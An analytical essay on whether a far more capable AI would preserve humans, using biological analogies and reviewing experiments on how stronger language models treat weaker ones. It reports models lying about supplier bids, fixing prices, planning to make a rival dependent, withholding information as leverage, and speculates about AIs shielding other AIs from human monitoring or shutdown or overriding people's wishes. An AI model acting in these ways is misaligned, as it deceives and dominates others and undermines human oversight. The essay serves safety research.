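Large organisations already depend on people in this way. In Filan's interview, Kulveit argues that states and companies treat people fairly well largely because people do most of their thinking and can bargain over it. If these organisations gradually move their thinking to AI systems, they could keep pursuing their goals while individuals lose influence. He compares this to countries that depend on income from oil or diamonds, which tend to be less democratic because the government needs its citizens less. Filan objects that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replies that such countries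 typically had decent institutions before the resources became important. If he is right, good institutions can outlast some of the dependence that supported them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and drill for its oil, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

### Cells in a body

The gap in capability between a body and its cells is much larger than the gap between a state and its citizens. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019), the biologist Michael Levin compares agents by their "cognitive light cone", the range of events in space and time that an agent can measure, model and try to affect. This range indicates how large the agent's goals can be. A bacterium may manage the sugar concentration around it, while a person can work for something that will happen after their death.

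Levin uses "goal" to mean only a state that a system works to reach or restore, as a thermostat does with temperature. In this sense, groups of cells pursue goals that no single cell can represent. When experimenters displaced the eyes and jaws of tadpoles, these organs moved along unusual paths and mostly settled into a normal frog face. A salamander's tail, grafted onto its side, slowly turned into a limb. One cell is much too small to detect the shape of a face or the length of a limb, so the cells must reach these goals together by exchanging signals.

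The body doesn't protect its cells for their own sake. The cells between a human embryo's fingers die so that the fingers can separate, and the immune system kills infected cells that might have recovered. *Bioelectric networks* (Levin, 2023) describes a person as having goals, preferences and memories that belong to the whole and not to its parts. A person can therefore flourish while billions of their cells die.

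Hamilton's rule explains why evolution could produce cells that die for the body's benefit. Almost all of a body's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so their relatedness, r, is about 1. A gene that makes a cell die can therefore spread if the body gains more offspring than the cell loses. A skin cell loses almost none by dying, because none of its descendants would outlive the body anyway.

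Cancer cells multiply in ways that harm the body. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) explains this through gap junctions, small channels that pass electrical and chemical signals directly between neighboring cells. It describes these channels as a way for many small selves to join into a larger one that can sense and remember more. If the connections fail, the self shrinks again. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy one, but it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

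*The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (2024) offers some support for this view. Flatworms and salamanders resist cancer even though they have many cells that can multiply and change type. Embryonic and regenerating tissue can also turn cancer cells back towards normal behaviour. Most human cancers involve genetic damage, so failed communication is probably only part of the explanation. Still, the findings suggest that cells need continual signals from their neighbours to keep serving the body.

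Cancer cells usually die with the body they damage. But one cancer in dogs spreads from animal to animal during mating, so it can survive the death of any one dog. It has outlived the dog it came from by thousands of years.

### Do larger goals bring more care?

Doctor, Witkowski, Levin and colleagues (2022) connect the size of an agent's goals with compassion in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*. They define stress as the difference between an agent's present state and its best state, care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the ability to find and pursue that relief. They conclude that the range of what an agent can care about largely determines how intelligent it is. They recommend the Buddhist bodhisattva's vow, to seek awakening for the sake of all sentient life, as a design principle for AI.

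This would directly challenge the orthogonality thesis if "care" meant concern for others' welfare, but the paper uses the word for anything that causes an agent stress and that the agent works to change. In that sense, a paperclip maximiser that is dissatisfied with every galaxy it hasn't yet turned into paperclips has an enormous range of care, even though it has no concern for anybody's welfare.

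Doctor and colleagues also argue that when an agent makes relieving others' stress one of its main goals, its range of goals and its intelligence both grow. This requires only that the sensors an agent uses to monitor itself start to monitor others too. But an agent can sense another's stress without wanting to relieve it, like the forester who learns the birds' calls only to scare them away.

An agent that wants more also can't necessarily achieve more. A child who wants to save every animal on Earth has larger goals than a plumber who wants to fix a boiler, but may be much worse at reaching them. In the paper, agents can care about things too distant for them to affect.

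It seems that caring about more people can lead someone to become more capable. For example, a doctor who starts treating patients abroad has a reason to learn their language. But someone who wanted to conquer the country would also have a reason to learn it.

### Mitochondria

Mitochondria are the parts of our cells that release most of the energy from food. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell more than a billion years ago. According to Mohseni, most of their genes later moved to the host's nucleus, which put the host in control of them. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes and can't live on their own.

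Even after so long, the interests of mitochondria and the nucleus match only as far as they reproduce together. In most flowering plants, mitochondria pass to the next generation through seeds but not through pollen. Some carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen, which can leave it more energy for seeds. Nuclear genes pass through both seeds and pollen, and many plants have evolved nuclear genes that restore pollen production.

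The partnership can also end. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors had them for a billion years. It lives without oxygen, so it didn't need them for energy in the usual way. Its ancestors probably still needed them to help make the clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins require. They then acquired genes from bacteria that could do this elsewhere in the cell, and the mitochondria disappeared. Mohseni uses the case to argue that a stronger partner may lose a weaker one it no longer needs. One organism doesn't show that this always happens, and nearly all complex cells have kept some form of mitochondrion.

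### Would a superintelligence identify with humans?

Some people hope that humans and a superintelligence will come to share an identity. The forum post *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a superintelligence joined to a person would add a third level of thought to the two that already exist. First-order cognition covers perception and learned reactions, and second-order cognition is monitoring one's own thoughts. At the third level, the superintelligence would identify with the person, exchange information with them in both directions, and predict their thoughts better than they could.

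The post sets five conditions for such a pair to count as one being. Every level must be able to influence what the being does, and the being must have a single view of what it should do. It needs a clear boundary and a way of remaining the same being through change. All its parts must work to maintain the same thing. A company and its employee don't meet the conditions because the employee may reasonably want a life outside work. A person and a superintelligence might meet them if the connection between brain and computer were good enough. The combined being would then want to preserve itself, and would therefore value its human part.

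The argument depends mostly on its conditions. To satisfy the last one, the post suggests feeding signals from the person's body into the system that rewards the AI. The AI's care for the person would then be built in, rather than come from intelligence or a shared identity. It might also be the wrong sort of care, since an AI rewarded for a calm heartbeat could keep the person sedated. And an agent that wants to preserve itself needn't preserve all its parts, just as people who identify with their bodies still let surgeons remove an appendix.

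The post includes a criticism that its author requested from an OpenAI research tool and couldn't answer. The tool warned that the person could become the junior partner and that the AI might override their wishes for their own good. The post compares handing decisions to the AI with leaving one's heartbeat to unconscious processes, but the AI would be far more capable than the conscious person.

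*Are We Their Chimps?* (2025), a later post by the same author, gives a shorter version of the argument. A superintelligence with enough knowledge would see humans as its precursors, somewhat as people see chimpanzees. It would share memories with humans and would also want to preserve itself. The post concludes that the superintelligence would act benevolently to preserve humans, but adds that people would still have to guide AI towards this result.

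The first commenter pointed out that chimpanzees don't have many rights. The author replied with the example of Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them. Another commenter doubted that Goodall did this because she was particularly intelligent, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The author answered that people have limited attention, and that a superintelligence could care about many more things. But a third commenter noted that people sacrifice chimpanzees' welfare for things they care about more. More attention wouldn't change that, because people who clear a forest for farmland may already know that chimpanzees live there.

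Other commenters objected that the conclusion doesn't follow. Humans identify with one another and want to survive, but it's still unclear whether they will act together to preserve humanity. "Identify" seems to have two meanings in the argument, recognising a relative and counting another as part of oneself. People identify with chimpanzees in the first sense, which gives them no selfish reason to protect chimpanzees. A superintelligence that wants to preserve itself would protect humans for that reason only if it counted them as part of itself.

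The author's reply to the problem of infanticide makes the theory hard to test. Mothers identify strongly with their babies, and some still kill them. The author says that such a mother either wasn't acting rationally or failed to maintain the unit that she and the child formed. If every failure shows that the bond was incomplete, we can't use the theory to predict whether a particular bond will hold. It might not help either if an AI sees humans as its makers. One commenter said that if they found proof of a creator, they would declare him incompetent and try to replace him.

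### What would hold people and AI together?

These cases suggest that a whole keeps its parts when it needs them, when both survive or die together, and when both reproduce by the same route. Identification seems to matter much less, since cells and mitochondria presumably don't identify with anything.

| Whole and part | Does the whole need the part? | Do they survive or die together? | Do they reproduce together? |
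|---|---|---|---|
| Body and liver cells | It needs a liver, but can replace any one cell | The cells die with the body, and the body dies without a liver | Yes, through the body's eggs or sperm |
| Cell and mitochondria | Nearly always | Nearly always | Mostly, with exceptions such as pollen |
| Company and employees | It needs staff, but can replace most individuals | No, since employees can leave | No |
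| Superintelligence and people | Probably at first | Only while it needs people to keep it running | No, since its copies need no human children |

People and AI would start out with some dependence on each other, but in Mohseni's bargaining model the protection this provides fades as the AI becomes independent. There would be little to link their survival or reproduction by default. An AI with backups in several places could survive a disaster that killed everyone, and it could copy itself without producing any more people. Humans could control the copying, as the nucleus controls much of what mitochondria do, but only as long as a much more capable AI couldn't get around the controls.

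Even a strong bond of this kind might protect humanity without protecting individuals. A body maintains its liver partly by replacing its cells. A superintelligence that needed a human population could treat people the same way, keeping their number steady and removing anyone who worked badly.

Designers could try to make AIs share the fate of particular people, for example by making each AI shut down permanently when its owner dies. If the AI wanted to keep running and couldn't remove the restriction, it would have a strong reason to keep its owner alive, which would also give it a reason to stop them from doing dangerous things such as climbing mountains.

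## How do stronger AI models treat weaker ones in experiments?

Language models of different strengths now trade, negotiate and work with one another, so researchers can observe how a stronger model treats a weaker one. The gaps in ability between these models are much smaller than the gap between a person and a superintelligence would be. The weaker model can usually follow what the stronger one says, and it can often refuse a deal.

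### Unequal bargains

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Each of 69 employees told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell, got $100 to spend, and left the bargaining to a Claude agent. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

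For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences aren't trivial. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 difference between buyers of the same item, so part of it probably comes from differences in which items were sold.

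The people Haiku represented didn't seem to notice that they got worse deals. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. A few dollars may have mattered less to people than what they ended up owning. But people who don't know they are getting worse deals won't complain or look for a better agent, so they lose some of their leverage.

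None of this suggests that Opus wanted to take advantage of Haiku. Both were bargaining for their owners, and Opus was better at it.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied a more formal bargain. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer had information about future demand. They paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini in 480 negotiations, all of which ended in agreement. Ignoring the cost of delay, the mixed pairs achieved 96.8 percent of the largest possible joint gain and pairs of identical models achieved 96.1 percent, but the difference wasn't significant. The stronger model took more of the gain whether it was buying or selling.

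| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

In the mixed pairs, GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average as a seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 also held out for slightly longer.

Instructions affected the outcome more than capability did. When Liang and Xu changed how patient each agent was told to be, the buyer's share in these pairings rose from about 26 percent to about 67 percent. Across companies, a model's general strength poorly predicted how well it bargained. Alibaba's most advanced model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models.

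In bargaining theory, the more patient side also does better, but the models exploited patience less than predicted. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, perfectly rational players would have left the buyer about 13 percent of the gain. The nine models in the study, each playing against itself, left the buyer about 40 percent. They may have learned a preference for even splits from human writing, or they may have failed to work out how much of an advantage patience gave.

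Misunderstanding can also put one side at a disadvantage. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports that models from different companies interpreted the same public announcements differently, so some earned less than others from the start, and the gap didn't close over ten rounds.

A weaker negotiator can catch up a lot with help. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a program that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round. In negotiations over several issues at once, the weaker models gained most, with Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rising from twelfth place to seventh. The researchers also tested trained business students against OpenAI's GPT-5, which negotiated at least as well as the students. So some people are already the weaker side in these negotiations, although they can still walk away.

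### Do stronger models pick on weaker ones?

A stronger model might lie to weaker ones or threaten them because they are easier to exploit. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,583 emails between models running competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models' instructions were to make a profit and didn't mention honesty. Another model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records.

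About 12.6 percent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to fix prices. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Google's Gemini 3 Pro to agree on prices for snacks and water. But Li and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models singled out weaker ones, and a model's skill at the business didn't predict how often it misbehaved. Circumstances were a better predictor. Receiving a dishonest or threatening email raised the odds of a similar reply by 65 percent, and running low on stock raised the odds of misbehaviour by 58 percent.

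This is mildly reassuring, but every model in the simulation had the same powers, so a weaker model could lie in return, cut its prices or refuse to trade.

Reports on newer models are less comforting. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a vending simulation while inventing supplier bids. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor buy its stock from Fable, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable was trying to gain the kind of power that republican theorists call domination. This was only one plan in one simulation, though, and misbehaviour has not risen steadily from one model to the next: according to the same report, the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 had mostly stopped using such tactics.

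### Does capability predict cooperation?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether models would help one another when they were told to cooperate and lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information, and each task required four pieces. Copies could ask one another for pieces they needed, and a copy that shared a piece also kept it. They were instructed to maximise the group's total earnings, but a copy earned nothing itself by sharing.

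Perfect play would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 percent of that number, while copies of the weaker o3-mini completed 50 percent, so a more capable model can cooperate less well. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16, which is far from significant. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, which leaves room for a fairly strong general trend in either direction.

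A group can do badly because its members won't share or because they are bad at asking for what they need. To tell these causes apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the necessary requests, and the models only had to decide whether to answer them. In another, the program answered every request truthfully, and the models had to ask for the right pieces and submit finished tasks.

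| Model | Normal game | Program makes the requests (tests willingness) | Program answers the requests (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Scores are given as percentages of perfect play. o3 did very well once it no longer had to rely on other copies of itself to share information, so it clearly understood the task. About 39 percent of its private notes discussed withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". When Yadav and colleagues gave models a small bonus for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled.

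However, the test makes the comparison between o3 and o3-mini harder to interpret. When the program made the requests, o3-mini did almost as badly as o3, and much worse than in the normal game, where it answered about 95 percent of requests. The automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini or made it behave differently, since unwillingness to share doesn't explain the drop alone.

A larger comparison suggests that training matters more than capability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games. The models were similarly good at coordinating and at thinking several steps ahead, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's size,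 reasoning ability or generation. Across generations, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash.

Within a company, stronger models sometimes cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger models about 70 percent, but they didn't face the same opponents. Affonso tested the nine most advanced models only against scripted strategies, while the cheaper ones also played one another. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5 percent after its partner had defected, so its overall rate depends heavily on whom it played. GPT-5 Nano's low rate can't be due to its opponents, because it almost never cooperated even after its partner had.

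The last round of a repeated game gives some evidence about why a model cooperates, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of a ten-round game, then never cooperated in the tenth, which is consistent with cooperating only to avoid retaliation. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. It might value cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso points out that it might simply not apply the reasoning that favours defecting at the end. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found that some recent models kept cooperating to the end of a 20-round game while others systematically defected in the last round.

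Improving one ability, such as memory, can reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play together for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Seeing more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In one game about trust, Google's Gemma-3-12B cooperated 51 percent of the time when it could see two past rounds but less than 10 percent when it could see 80. The models kept retaliating for old betrayals they could still see. Much of the cooperation returned when the researchers replaced the record with an invented history of cooperation. In the human experiments, by contrast, players who were better at keeping track of a plan cooperated more.

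These studies mostly pair models with copies of themselves, similar models or scripted players. These partners have the same moves available as the model, so the results may not show how models would treat a weaker partner.

### When a model is in charge

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports on groups of four models that shared a resource. In some groups, certain members could take from the resource first or had greater rights to it. The cooperation seen among equals did not carry over to these groups. All the models in a group were the same, so the change came from their unequal positions, not a gap in capability.

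In most experiments of this kind, researchers decide who has power, but stronger models also tend to gain influence when nobody assigns it to them. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes networks in which models from companies such as OpenAI and Google generally became more central than open-source models. This fits the expectation that more capable agents will gain power over time.

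What a model says may not reveal how it uses its power. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) simulated a trading firm in which the same Llama model played every role. A manager reviewed two traders and divided two units of capital between them. When the founder's instructions attached consequences to the traders' performance, the average gap between their shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85 units. But the manager explicitly threatened to take capital away in just 0.3 percent of its messages. Much of the increase came from one set of instructions, and the evidence is weak without that set.

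*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how often five recent models would comfort, help or protect another model when they had the chance, sometimes at the expense of their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 38 percent of the time, and the other models between 27 and 32 percent. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were kinder when they were in charge. When a subordinate had received abusive comments, they comforted it 43 percent of the time, but they supported a struggling equal only 14 percent of the time. Because the situations were different, authority may not have caused all of that gap.

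Cassel and colleagues also asked Opus 4.8 to design experiments that could harm another model, if models can be harmed at all, for example by giving it an impossible task. They named 66 different models as subjects, and Opus expressed more concern about the larger ones. The rank correlation between its concern and the subject's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was 0.86. Adding the subject's score on a knowledge test to its size didn't improve predictions of Opus's concern. In one case, Opus reasoned that lying to a very small model "isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

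This is reasonable if larger models are more likely to be able to suffer. People do something similar, since fewer of them favoured the human over the chimpanzee as the chimpanzee's abilities increased. If a superintelligent AI compares others with itself, people could count for less and less as AI systems grow, but if it uses a fixed standard, they wouldn't lose standing just because something larger existed. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because Opus 4.8 made all the judgments.

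Opus also favoured its own kind. In one test, Cassel and colleagues gave some agents false labels. Opus shared resources 51 percent of the time with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Opus, but only 15 percent of the time with another Opus agent labelled as GPT-5.5. Many people in the rescue studies also thought that everyone should look after their own kind, a principle that would not lead Opus to look after humans.

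When Opus was monitoring conversations, it always stepped in to stop one agent abusing another if this left fewer than three other conversations unchecked, but it did so less often as that number rose. An agent with limited concern for others would behave this way, but the behavior is also sensible if the other conversations might contain agents who need help.

Cassel and colleagues don't claim to know why the models acted kindly. The models might have been following human manners or trying to get the work done. Real concern for other AI systems could also be bad for people, because an AI might protect those systems from human monitoring or shutdown.

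Animals are a harder test of a model's concern for the weak, since they can't ask it for help. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports that models tend to excuse or stay neutral about practices that severely harm animals, especially farmed ones. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes earlier work in which models recognised when statements were prejudiced against animals but rarely condemned those statements. Many people have the same attitudes, and models have probably learned them from human writing.

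A model's statements about animals may not predict how it treats them. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a more informative test by measuring whether agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

### The Shepherd Test

A very capable AI might look after weaker agents and also use them, as farmers do with their animals. Short games with fixed roles are unlikely to show whether it does. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes the Shepherd Test to examine whether an AI can care for weaker agents, control them, use them for its own purposes even at their expense, and morally justify what it does.

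One proposed experiment involves a household robot that earns rewards only for how well the whole home runs. It shares the home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that often malfunctions, and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot could free the cleaning robot, keep the toy out of the way, or let the pet's battery run down. Researchers could then ask it to explain its choices. There are no results yet.

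The test's formal version gives the AI four scores between 0 and 1, for how much it uses weaker agents, controls them, cares for them without directly benefiting, and prioritises its own survival. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 for use, control and self-preservation. It must also show some care, within two limits that Bouneffouf and colleagues don't specify. A robot that always helped weaker agents and never used or controlled them would therefore fail.

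An AI that passes would therefore treat weaker agents roughly as people treat livestock. A pass could be a useful warning sign, but it isn't evidence that the AI is safe. Bouneffouf and colleagues don't clearly separate the two when they write that an AI that passes would recognise the risks of domesticating humans and avoid doing so, which the four scores don't ensure. The scores also don't measure moral justification, although an articulate AI could probably justify almost anything.

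A test of whether weaker agents were safe would need nearly the opposite standard for passing. The stronger agent would have to show a lot of care for the weaker ones and do little to use or control them. The test would also have to continue after the weaker agents could no longer offer anything or retaliate. In the household example, researchers could make the cleaning robot obsolete and see whether the household robot still frees it when it gets stuck.
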